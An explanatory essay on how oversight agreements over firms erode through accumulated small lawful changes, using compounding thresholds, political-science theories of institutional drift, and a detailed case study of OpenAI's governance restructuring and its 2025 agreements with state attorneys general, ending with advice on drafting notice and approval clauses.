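# Protecting oversight agreements from gradual erosion through many small changes

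## How an oversight agreement can weaken without being broken

An oversight agreement is a binding arrangement that gives a body outside a firm's management the power to watch, approve or stop some of what the firm does. This overseer may be a regulator, a court monitor, a trust, a nonprofit board or a committee. Governments and courts tend to use such agreements when they will let a company merge, restructure or run an essential service, but do not trust its management to protect the public afterwards.

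Oversight agreements often fail slowly. The firm makes one lawful change, then another, and some years later the overseer can do much less than it could at the start, although nobody has breached the agreement. Erosion is this gradual loss of the overseer's effective power.

Most oversight agreements have the same parts. Protected powers are the actions the overseer can take, such as reviewing a decision, appointing a director or halting a product. Information rights set out what the firm must tell the overseer and when. For instance, a notice clause requires the firm to report a listed change before making it. To stop the change, the overseer needs an approval right, which lets it withhold consent. The agreement also has a duration, sometimes with a sunset, a date or condition on which an obligation ends automatically. An amendment rule determines who may alter the text, and an enforcement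 clause names the court or the penalty.

Oversight agreements take different legal forms. A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own order at the parties' request. The court then supervises compliance and can punish disobedience as contempt. A merger remedy is a condition that a competition authority or court sets for allowing a merger. It may require the merged firm to sell a business or to supply its rivals on fair terms for ten years. A sale is soon complete, but someone has to monitor the supply terms for the full ten years.

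Utility licence conditions bind companies that run networks such as water or electricity, usually without competitors. The regulator can use these conditions to build a ring-fence, a set of legal and financial barriers that keep the utility's assets and decisions out of its parent company's reach. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities and may agree not to oppose a charity's restructuring on stated terms, as in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Founders and sellers can also write oversight into a company's ownership by giving a trust, or the holder of a special share, the right to elect directors or veto certain decisions, as the AI developer Anthropic did with its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

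A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. PBC status changes the directors' duties but does not by itself create an overseer.

### Why lawful steps add up

Someone checking for a breach ordinarily looks at one change at a time, asking whether it needed consent and whether it was large enough to count. They also compare it only with the position just before the change. Both habits are reasonable. Drafters include thresholds such as "material" to avoid litigation over trivial edits, and once the parties have amended a text, the amended text is the agreement. Together, however, these habits mean that nobody measures how far the terms have moved from what the parties originally agreed.

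Suppose an overseer reviews 100 kinds of decision. Under the agreement, a revision is material, and so needs consent, only if it removes more than 10% of the kinds then under review. The firm revises the list ten times and removes 5% each time.

| Revision | Decisions still under review | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 90.3 | 5% | 9.8% |
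| 3 | 85.7 | 5% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 77.4 | 5% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 59.9 | 5% | 40.1% |

No single revision comes near the threshold, but only about 60% of the original decisions remain after ten. In general, if each revision removes a share s of the remaining decisions, a fraction (1 − s)ⁿ survives n revisions. The threshold limits s but not n, so it doesn't guarantee the overseer any minimum level of power. A firm that cut 9.9% each time would leave the overseer with less than half of the original decisions after seven revisions.

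Either of two tests would have caught the third revision. One compares each revision with the baseline, the written record of the overseer's powers, information, staff and money on the day the agreement begins. The other, an aggregation rule, adds up related changes over a period and tests the total against the threshold. Even the 60% figure may make the result look better than it is, because it counts all decisions equally and the firm may have removed the ones that mattered.

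Real revisions are less regular than this, and some strengthen commitments while others weaken them. The best available count of revisions comes from AI companies' safety frameworks, published policies that state how developers will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. These frameworks are not oversight agreements, but they show repeated revision by firms that need no overseer's consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that laboratories revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally and do not have to justify their safety decisions before any forum.

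*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The same revisions also added 173 new commitments. Where a developer had published an account of its revision, a reader could not identify 64% of the material changes from that account. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the general topic counts. By the stricter measure, readers could not identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

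Language models did the first round of coding and the later checks, and no human coded independently of the author. The coders agreed well on the direction of a change but much less on whether a partial mention counted as an announcement, so the 75% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure. Zhu also concludes that an auditor who works only from a company's current text accepts every unannounced change as part of the new baseline.

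None of this requires a plan. Zhu infers no intent, and discusses one explanation that needs none, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation, specialisation can keep every department from seeing the sum of the organisation's own deviations. (That would explain patchy reporting. It would not explain why the weakenings in particular go unreported.)

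### The routes of erosion

An overseer can lose power in at least seven ways:

- Redefining terms. Google DeepMind dropped the example "2x" and the years 2020–2024 from a threshold about accelerating AI research, leaving "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while its announcement spoke of capability levels being "sharpened".
- Moving activity to an uncovered entity. A firm that must clear each product with a monitor launches the next one from a new sister company.
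- Replacing the overseer's members. A parent company gains influence over who sits on an independent board, the kind of struggle that the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had with its owners.
- Starving the overseer of staff or information. The firm doubles in size while the monitor keeps the same four analysts.
- Tolerated lapses. The quarterly report comes late, then twice a year, and by the time anyone objects the firm can point to an established practice.
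- Relaxed terms. OpenAI's commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" survived its next framework only as a discretionary clause on outside evaluation.
- Expiry. A ten-year condition ends on its date although the firm is as dominant as ever.

The DeepMind and OpenAI examples come from Zhu, who could find them by comparing two versions of a document. Comparison reveals redefined and relaxed terms, but it misses cases where the firm moves an activity, withholds what the overseer needs or lets a duty lapse, because the text stays the same. To stop firms from moving an activity to a sister company, drafters try adding an anti-circumvention clause, which forbids reaching a prohibited result by a path the agreement does not name. Expiry also differs from the other changes because the parties agreed to it at the start.

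These routes also make one another more likely. New board members may be more willing to overlook a late report or agree to relax a requirement, and a board that has done both for some years is in a weak position to argue for renewal.

### Salami tactics

Strategists described this pattern long before anyone applied it to AI companies. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off ever-larger parts of their own party, like slices of salami. The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War. In *The Art of Commitment*, he wrote that a child must have invented the tactic. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with both feet in it, then stands, then wades, arguing at each stage that nothing has changed. Before long, the parents are telling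 the child not to swim out of sight.

Schelling's explanation is that nobody can define a commitment in full detail, and even people who guard their rights jealously will overlook a small trespass when a lawsuit would cost more than it was worth. So there is "some threshold below which the commitment is just not operative", and usually nobody knows exactly where it lies. An opponent can probe for it with a step that looks accidental, then apologise and withdraw if someone objects. If nobody objects, the step becomes a precedent. Schelling also describes landlords who turn off the water and electricity instead of evicting a tenant by force. A firm does roughly the same when it withholds what its overseer needs to do its work.

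Gradual erosion can fail as a tactic. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used it in Cuba for a long time without realising that American patience had limits. He suggested that a defender who cannot respond to every small trespass should sometimes respond to one unpredictably, to make loopholes less tempting. An overseer such as a regulator can follow this advice only in part. Unlike a state, it can't be unreasonable on purpose, because it has to give reasons that will stand up in court. But it can still pick small changes at random and examine them closely.

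The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, drawn from a 2003 law review article, explains why voters and legislators let small changes pass, and the explanation applies fairly well to overseers. People have limited time and spend it on large proposals. On small ones they defer to institutions they generally trust, and reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a sequence. The article claims only that this happens sometimes, since people who oppose any tax increase might fight ten two-point increases harder than a single jump from 20% to 40%. An overseer with paid staff and a standing duty to review changes ought to behave more like those opponents, if its budget allows.

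*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a different danger, in which each step changes the person who will judge the next. Its example is Gandhi being offered money to take pills, each of which makes him slightly less pacifist. After five pills, he no longer objects to a sixth that he would have refused at the start. The paper proposes that he set a limit in advance, with a penalty for crossing it that he cannot cancel once the pills have changed him. Committees have the same problem, since members who have approved five cuts to oversight will tend to find the sixth unremarkable.

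### Drift, layering, conversion and displacement

Schelling's cases all involve an adversary who is pushing. Political scientists who study welfare states and legislatures have found that institutions also weaken when nobody pushes, or when opponents only block repairs. Hacker (2004) called this "drift" in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*. The effect of a policy changes while its structure stays much the same, usually because the conditions around it have changed.

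His main illustration is an American pensions law of 1974. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation, and corporations rushed to set up such plans. After that, they only had to prevent Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily. This closely resembles moving activity to an entity that an agreement doesn't cover, except that here the lawmakers themselves had created the exemption.

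Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, add that official inaction does not preserve the status quo. A regulator becomes less able to enforce its rules when the activity it inspects grows faster than its staff of inspectors, even if no posts are cut. Lawmakers therefore try to write automatic updates into laws, such as benefits that rise with inflation.

Drift is one of four modes of gradual change that Mahoney and Thelen distinguish in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. Which mode they expect depends on how easily defenders of the existing rules can veto a change and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing those rules. The last column applies the scheme to oversight agreements.

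| Mode | What happens to the rules | Where Mahoney and Thelen expect it | In an oversight agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Weak vetoes, little discretion | The firm adopts a new charter without the overseer's powers |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones and alter how they work | Strong vetoes, little discretion | A new management committee decides which cases reach the overseer |
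| Drift | The rules stay the same while conditions change | Strong vetoes, much discretion | The business grows tenfold and the overseer's staff does not |
| Conversion | The rules stay the same but people use them for other ends | Weak vetoes, much discretion | A safety review turns into a check that the forms are complete |

Researchers disagree about when drift is likely. Hacker expected it where rules leave little discretion, because opponents who could bend a policy from inside would do that instead. Mahoney and Thelen expect it where discretion is high. But all three expect drift where formal change is hard to push through, and this matters more to someone drafting an agreement. A right to approve amendments protects well against displacement but does little about drift, because a veto can only block action, and stopping drift requires someone to act. Mahoney and Thelen locate gradual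 change in the gaps between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement, which an amendment clause alone does not close.

### Telling adaptation from erosion

A serious argument against holding an agreement to its original terms is that circumstances change, and a term that made sense when the parties signed it can become useless or harmful. For example, a 1945 consent decree barred a railway and its unions from making union-shop agreements, which require employees to join the union, because federal law then prohibited them. Congress legalised such agreements in 1951, and the unions asked the trial court to modify the decree, but it declined. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was an error, because a consent decree is a judicial act and not merely a contract, and the trial court should not have kept forbidding what the law now expressly allowed.

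Rigid terms also encourage evasion. Galvin and Hacker observe that when people cannot change a rule that no longer fits, they build workarounds, which bring new complications, and the pressure for revision keeps growing. A firm stuck with a pointless reporting duty may well persuade its overseer to overlook non-compliance, which is a bad habit for both, or campaign to scrap the whole agreement.

Gradual change can also strengthen an institution. Mahoney and Thelen cite the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress made very weak in 1964 to get the Civil Rights Act passed. Officials and civil rights groups brought cases, and the courts read the law broadly, which produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Freezing an agreement on its first day would prevent this kind of strengthening too.

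A firm's explanation for revising its framework may help outsiders judge whether it has learned something or is backing away from its commitments, but even a sincere explanation can leave out most of what changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some developers had weakened commitments without clear justification, and suggested that change logs with reasons could help outsiders tell the difference. When Anthropic issued the third version of its framework, it explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments. Zhu still counted 58 material changes out of 86 that a reader could not identify from that explanation.

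A better test adapts Hacker's question about the welfare state, which was whether it still provided the protection that had once defined it, whatever had happened to its formal rules. For an oversight agreement, this becomes two questions. Does the danger that the agreement was meant to guard against still exist? And after all the changes since the baseline, not only the latest one, can the overseer still detect that danger and stop it? If the danger has gone, the overseer's powers may properly shrink, as in the railway case. If the danger remains and the overseer can still detect and stop it, the changes are adaptation, even if the text looks nothing like the original. If the overseer no longer can, they are erosion, however good the reasons for each change.

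For the ten revisions of 5%, the result of the test depends on what they removed. An overseer concerned with product safety would lose nothing of value if they removed office leases and catering contracts, but it would lose its purpose well before the tenth revision if they removed product launches. The test also works when nobody has amended the agreement. If a monitor's four analysts can no longer read what the firm sends them, the monitor fails the second question even though the text is intact.

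The test's weak point is the word "meant", because the parties may have meant different things. Mahoney and Thelen note that institutions often begin as ambiguous compromises between people who agree on the means but not the goals. A firm and an attorney general may sign the same agreement for different reasons, and ten years later each will remember the purpose that suits it. The test is therefore only as reliable as what the parties wrote down, before the first change, about the danger and the overseer's ability to meet it.

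## Recording the starting point before anything changes

A baseline should open with a sentence or two on the danger that the parties want to guard against, and then answer five questions about each of the overseer's powers:

- Who holds it?
- What does it cover?
- What information does the holder get, and from whom?
- What staff and money can the holder use?
- How could the holder lose it?

The drafter should date the record, attach every document it relies on, and have both sides sign it while they still agree on the answers.

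Charters and contracts usually settle the first two questions. They say much less about the other three, so a baseline that lists only formal rights can be accurate and still badly overstate what the overseer can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found this out in November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. As Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts, nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which was both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier of computing power. Within days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. A baseline entry for the board's power to dismiss him might have looked like this:

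| Question | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The nonprofit's board | The board, if staff and Microsoft accept the decision |
| What does it cover? | The chief executive of the whole group | The same, but the dismissal lasted only days |
| What information? | The board oversees the entire organisation | Former directors later testified that Altman had misled them |
| What staff? | The company, not the nonprofit, employs most people | Nearly all of them sided with Altman |
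| How could the board lose it? | OpenAI changes its structure | Staff threaten to leave together and Microsoft offers them jobs |

Everything in the middle column stayed true throughout the crisis. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers even argue that the nonprofit came out of the crisis "stronger than ever", citing five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Those are real gains, but none would stop the staff from threatening to leave again.

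Nobody could have filled in the right-hand column with certainty beforehand. A drafter can fill it in more accurately by asking when the holder last used each power and what happened. If the holder has never used a power, the next step is to find out who could make the holder back down.

### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to October 2025

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they did not want a company answerable to shareholders, particularly Google, to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit did the research itself and raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of lawyers, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees. Its directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose, and the attorneys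 general of Delaware and California could enforce those duties.

Four years later OpenAI (2019) announced that it needed billions of dollars for computing and would raise the money through a new "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, 100 times for the first round, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes".

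The overseer in the table below is the nonprofit's board. The entries for December 2024 and May 2025 describe plans.

| Date | Step | Overseer's position against the previous step | Against 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Founders create the nonprofit | – | The board runs everything and there are no investors |
| March 2019 | The nonprofit creates the capped-profit company | Keeps control, gains capital, loses its freedom from investors | Weaker, since investors and staff now profit from what the board decides |
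| 2021–2023 | New investors get lower caps, then the press reports that caps will rise | Gains a larger claim on future profits, then perhaps loses it | Unclear, because the caps are private |
| November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman and takes him back | Keeps its formal rights, loses most of the directors who had used them | Much weaker in practice |
| May–September 2024 | The board creates and then reforms a safety committee | Gains a body that concentrates on safety | A partial recovery, since the 2015 board could stop any project itself |
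| December 2024 | OpenAI proposes to release the company from nonprofit control | Would lose control and keep shares | Oversight of the business would end |
| May 2025 | OpenAI drops that part of the plan | Regains control, loses the caps | Weaker, since it would choose the company's directors and no longer manage the company |
| October 2025 | The recapitalization replaces capped interests with ordinary shares | Gains binding conditions on safety, a 26% stake and a chance of more | Strong on safety decisions, much weaker on everything else |

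Outsiders never had a complete record of OpenAI's profit caps, though a cap is a number and should be easy to record. OpenAI negotiated the caps investor by investor. Microsoft, which became its preferred commercial partner in July 2019, was not in the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects what came out later. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI did not acknowledge. At that rate a cap doubles in under four years. If the rise applied to the first investors, their limit would go from 100 times their money to about 620 times in ten years. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) still describes the size of the cap as not transparent.

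This makes it hard to judge what the nonprofit gave up in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. Before that, the nonprofit had reportedly held about 2%, plus the right to all profits above the caps. The new stake pays the nonprofit more if OpenAI does moderately well, but probably less if it does spectacularly well, which is the case the caps were meant for. In 2019, OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

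A warrant makes up some of the difference by giving the nonprofit more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. A baseline should therefore record the overseer's money and independence separately, because the same change can increase one and reduce the other.

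The record should also list shares and control separately. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had ceded almost three-quarters of nonprofit control to investors and employees. That is roughly the proportion of shares the nonprofit doesn't hold, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director of the new public benefit corporation (PBC). It is unclear how much control this gives it in practice, since nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board.

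OpenAI's safety committee shows what happens when an agreement refers to practice without recording it. The board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September it reformed the committee under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, and Altman left. The agreement with the attorneys general preserves the committee's powers, up to halting a model's release, "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". That wording rightly protects more than formal rights. But as Not For Private Gain points out, the scope of those powers apparently depends on a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. If someone claims in 2030 that the committee used to see certain test results before each release, the public will have no way to check. Attaching a schedule that answered the five questions would have been an easy remedy.

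### Choosing the date to measure from

Whether OpenAI's nonprofit overseer ended up better off depends heavily on the starting date used for comparison. Not For Private Gain called the October 2025 result a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but, on nonprofit control, a "significant downgrade" from the structure OpenAI had used since 2019. Both judgements are right. The December plan would have left the nonprofit with shares and a charity programme in health care, education and science, so almost any retreat from it would have looked like a gain.

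This is a general hazard for overseers. When a firm asks for a great deal and then settles for half, everyone may be relieved, regardless of how much power the overseer had before the request. This can happen whether or not the firm planned it.

Altman himself had supplied a better point of comparison. In May 2023 he told Congress about five safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission:

| Safeguard in May 2023 | Position in October 2025 |
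|---|---|
| The nonprofit fully controls the business | Narrower: it appoints the directors and can block safety and security decisions |
| Directors must put the mission first | Narrower: the PBC's directors must do so only on safety and security |
| A majority of the board is independent | Kept |
| Investors' and employees' profits have a cap | Gone |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | Gone |

Six months after he gave that list, the November crisis showed that the first safeguard was weaker than it sounded. A public statement by the firm's chief executive is still a useful baseline, because the firm can't easily dismiss it as a critic's invention.

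### The word "safely"

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School, noticed that the word "safely" had disappeared from the mission statement in OpenAI's 2024 tax filing, which became public in November 2025. Fortune reported that he saw this as evidence of a company giving up safety to make more money. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said the removal was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and the Foundation can veto decisions on safety grounds. OpenAI still talks about safety. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* quotes its website as saying that the mission requires advancing "capability, safety, and positive impact" together.

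Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI has had several mission texts. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation included funding research and open-sourcing technology "when applicable". In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and mentioned safety only when explaining how it would do this. So the shorter wording was already in use before it first appeared in the tax filing.

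A mission statement can set the standard for how directors use their power. The attorneys general require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. If that mission doesn't mention safety, a director could argue that a risky but very useful model benefits humanity on balance. The attorneys general also made the PBC adopt OpenAI's Charter, whose principles include long-term safety, and this makes that argument harder. However, the PBC's certificate of incorporation does not include the Charter's commitments.

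Fried is probably right about the effect today. But his reason holds only while the other protections last, and he told Gioino that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement to help a stock-market listing. The missing word belongs in the baseline as a small loss that would grow if the veto or the Charter were also lost.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's lawyers sent their letter to California's attorney general on 15 May 2025, in reply to a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. Their main argument is that an overseer has nothing important to oversee if the company has fallen behind. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, and donations could never have paid for it. By 2025 Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in a year on AI infrastructure, and Google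 planned to spend $75 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because its structure did not offer ordinary shares, and those who did invest made their money conditional on changes. If OpenAI could not compete, the lawyers wrote, AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission at all.

They also denied that OpenAI was removing the nonprofit from control. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, and any change of mission or sale of control would need its consent. With its new shares, it might become the best-resourced charity in history.

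The argument about capital is strong. It appeals to the same danger that led to the nonprofit's creation, AGI in the hands of a company that puts profit first, and it explains why the 2015 arrangement could not continue unchanged. It also explains the end of the caps fairly well, but it explains less well why directors' duties had to change. In the same letter, the lawyers described the existing company as one with "profit always subordinated to the social mission", and then said that directors of the PBC would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and other people the company affects. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* similarly objects that the plan kept the appearance of nonprofit control while weakening its substance. The attorneys general later added the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

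The lawyers were also a little unfair to accuse the petitioners of misconceptions for saying that the nonprofit would lose control of the core work. On 9 April, the date of the petition, OpenAI's published plan was still for the PBC to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". OpenAI changed that plan only on 5 May.

### Why the overseer kept losing ground

One explanation starts with the people OpenAI paid in shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by making it dirty. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so each feels free to sell. Boards that want to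 stay in charge therefore make their companies dirty before a bidder arrives.

OpenAI had what the chapter calls "superstakeholders" rather than many small shareholders. These are employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in the company's future profits and whom it cannot do without. According to the chapter, the founders shielded the board from investors but then gave the same financial incentive to people with far more leverage. A share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

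This also fits Hacker's idea of drift. The board's right to dismiss Altman stayed the same from 2019 to 2023, while the staff's shares and the company's dependence on Microsoft grew.

The chapter presents its account of what happened in November 2023 as speculation. During the crisis, outside investors were backing out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero, which gave staff a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI's lawyers say there is "zero support" for the claim that money was the staff's only motive. The threat to resign doesn't settle the question, because employees could have made it whether they believed in Altman or wanted to sell their shares. For the baseline, their motive matters less than the leverage the threat created.

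Amoral drift has a mixed record as a general theory. The chapter appeared after the 2019 restructuring, the 2023 crisis and the December 2024 plan, so its fit with those steps is weak evidence for it. Later events are a better test. OpenAI's May 2025 letter confirmed that the structure was under financial pressure, but the pressure it described came largely from ordinary investors, whom the chapter had called a "virtually nonexistent threat". The overseer then regained some control because two attorneys general used their legal power over the charity. Amoral drift would not have predicted that, although the chapter does conclude that society should not leave AI risk to private arrangements.

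The chapter's proposed remedies include giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals, and borrowing cheaply through debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that a board that has already drifted should not do the measuring, and that few investors would buy the debt.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) emphasises the need for capital. She compares Google, an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and with Anthropic, which combines a PBC with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but she concludes that they all settle conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their structure. In *Coming Soon* (2026), which announces the report, she adds that stock-market listings will weaken the incentive to put mission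 first but also give outsiders new tools through shareholder activism and securities law.

Three companies are a small sample, and Google adds little, since nobody would expect an ordinary company to put its mission before profit. The two informative cases are in the same industry and under the same pressure to raise money. The comparison therefore supports Lévesque's narrower claim, that structure alone does not force a company to keep to its mission, better than the broader claim that structure makes no difference. OpenAI's history counts against the broader claim, since the attorneys general could bargain in 2025 only because a charity still controlled the business. Nonprofit control survived in part, although the caps, which investors had most reason to dislike, disappeared completely.

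Both explanations are relevant to the baseline's fifth question, how the overseer could lose a power. The answer should list those who supply money, skilled labour and computing that the firm cannot replace, and what each would gain if the overseer gave way. For OpenAI in October 2025, the list would begin with Microsoft's 27% stake, the computing power it supplied and the shares held by staff.

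## Writing notice and approval clauses

Once the parties have signed a baseline, they must agree which changes the firm has to report and which need the overseer's consent. Drafters must settle seven points: whether the overseer gets notice or approval, what triggers the duty, who decides whether a change is material, what a complete notice contains, how long the overseer has to respond, whether the firm must delay the change in the meantime, and who pays for expert advice.

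### Notice or approval

The choice between a notice clause and an approval right matters most when the overseer does nothing, because the change then goes ahead unless the overseer's approval was required. An understaffed or divided overseer therefore tends to do better with an approval right. An overseer with only a notice clause also needs some other legal power to stop a change, usually a right to sue, and must then persuade a judge.

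The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices mergers, has gone back and forth on requiring companies to get approval for later deals. It often sets merger remedies in a settlement called a consent order. The FTC says that until 1995 it required every company that had broken the law in an earlier merger to get its approval for later deals in at least the same product and geographic market. These requirements typically lasted ten years and exempted very small deals. The agency dropped the practice in June 1995 because a federal statute already made companies report large mergers in advance, but it kept an exception for extraordinary circumstances. Jenner & Block's *FTC Reverses Quarter-Century of Enforcement Policy* explains that the exception typically covered companies with a history of anticompetitive deals too small for the reporting rules.

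In 2021 the commissioners reversed this in two 3–2 party-line votes, repealing the 1995 policy in July and making prior approval a standard term of merger settlements in October. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Plans to Impose Prior Approval Requirements for Future Transactions* quotes Holly Vedova, then head of the agency's competition bureau, as saying that firms would think twice about a buying binge "because the FTC can simply say no".

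PYMNTS's *Going Backwards*, a critique of the 2021 policy, lists the majority's reasons. One was that challenging mergers strains a limited staff and budget, and another was that the agency might never hear about harmful deals below the reporting threshold. The concern about unreported deals supports only a notice clause, since notice would be enough to alert the agency. The strain on staff and budget supports an approval clause, because requiring approval moves the work of making a case from the agency to the firm. The critique also disputes the majority's claim that it was simply returning to the old policy.

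The FTC went on to put prior approval in nearly 80% of its merger consent orders, according to PYMNTS's *Red Light, Yellow Light* (2026), but as of June 2026 the Trump administration had abandoned the practice. An overseer's interest in approval rights can evidently change with its leadership. A drafter who wants an approval right should write it into the agreement and not rely on the overseer's general policy. Even then, officials who dislike the right may approve every request.

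An overseer that must approve everything becomes a slow second layer of management and shares the blame for whatever it approves. It makes more sense to require approval only for the few changes that could disable the overseer, and notice of the rest.

### What triggers the duty

A drafter can specify which changes require notice or approval by listing them ("any change to the committee's charter") or by describing their effect ("any change that makes it harder for the committee to stop a release"). Both sides can apply a list without arguing, but it covers only what the drafter thought of. An effect test also covers changes the drafter didn't foresee, though the firm can deny that a change has the effect. It is usually best to use both, with the list for ordinary cases and the effect test for anything the list misses.

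Materiality clauses are harder to write. If the firm decides which changes are material, the overseer never hears about the ones the firm considers trivial, so it can't dispute them. Zhu's count of unannounced changes to safety frameworks suggests that an overseer could miss many changes this way. But a small overseer couldn't keep up with full reports of every change. As a reasonable compromise, the firm could log every change to certain documents in a line or two, and the overseer could choose which changes need a full notice.

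### Time, contents and cost

The overseer's review period should start only when it has a complete notice, because otherwise the firm can send a vague letter and let the period run out. A complete notice would include the old and new wording, the reasons for the change, the board papers, any related changes planned, and the effect on each baseline entry. The period should also pause while the overseer waits for answers to its questions.

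A long review period doesn't help much unless the agreement bars the firm from making the change until the period ends. Otherwise, by the time the overseer objects, the firm may have already issued the shares or dismissed the staff, and a court will be reluctant to reverse what it has done.

Expert review of a large transaction can cost more than a public overseer has budgeted. If the overseer pays, a firm can use up its budget by submitting complicated proposals. A firm that has to pay will want a limit on the amount. Clauses commonly limit it to "reasonable" costs, which works tolerably well if the overseer can hire its experts first and argue about the bill later.

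### The California and Delaware agreements, clause by clause

The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI, dated 27 October 2025, has 28 paragraphs. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a similar Statement of No Objection the next day. Not For Private Gain (2026) compares the two documents paragraph by paragraph and finds few differences.

Both documents set up two levels of oversight. The nonprofit has approval rights over the PBC, while the attorneys general mostly get notice. California's attorney general can refuse consent to ending the memorandum, but must go to court to block anything OpenAI does under it.

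**Paragraph 2** lets the nonprofit keep control of the PBC "so long as" it holds Class N stock, which carries the power to appoint the PBC's directors. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up those shares. The nonprofit has the "sole" power to appoint directors but not the sole power to remove them. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit has a 26% stake, so if each share carries one vote, holders of about 90% of the other shares could remove directors without its agreement. If new share issues cut its stake to 20%, about 83% would be enough.

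**Paragraph 7** lists six actions for which the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
- amending the charter article that states its mission
- selling the company or material assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating other stock that votes on directors, with exceptions for Class B stock
- amending the charter or bylaws in a way that "disproportionately and adversely" affects the Class N holder's rights

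The list covers ownership well but management less well, because a bylaw can weaken oversight without changing the rights of any class of shares. For example, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the analysis, bylaws from October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The memorandum has no rule on dismissing the chief executive, so if the PBC raised the requirement to 80%, it could argue that paragraph 7 did not apply.

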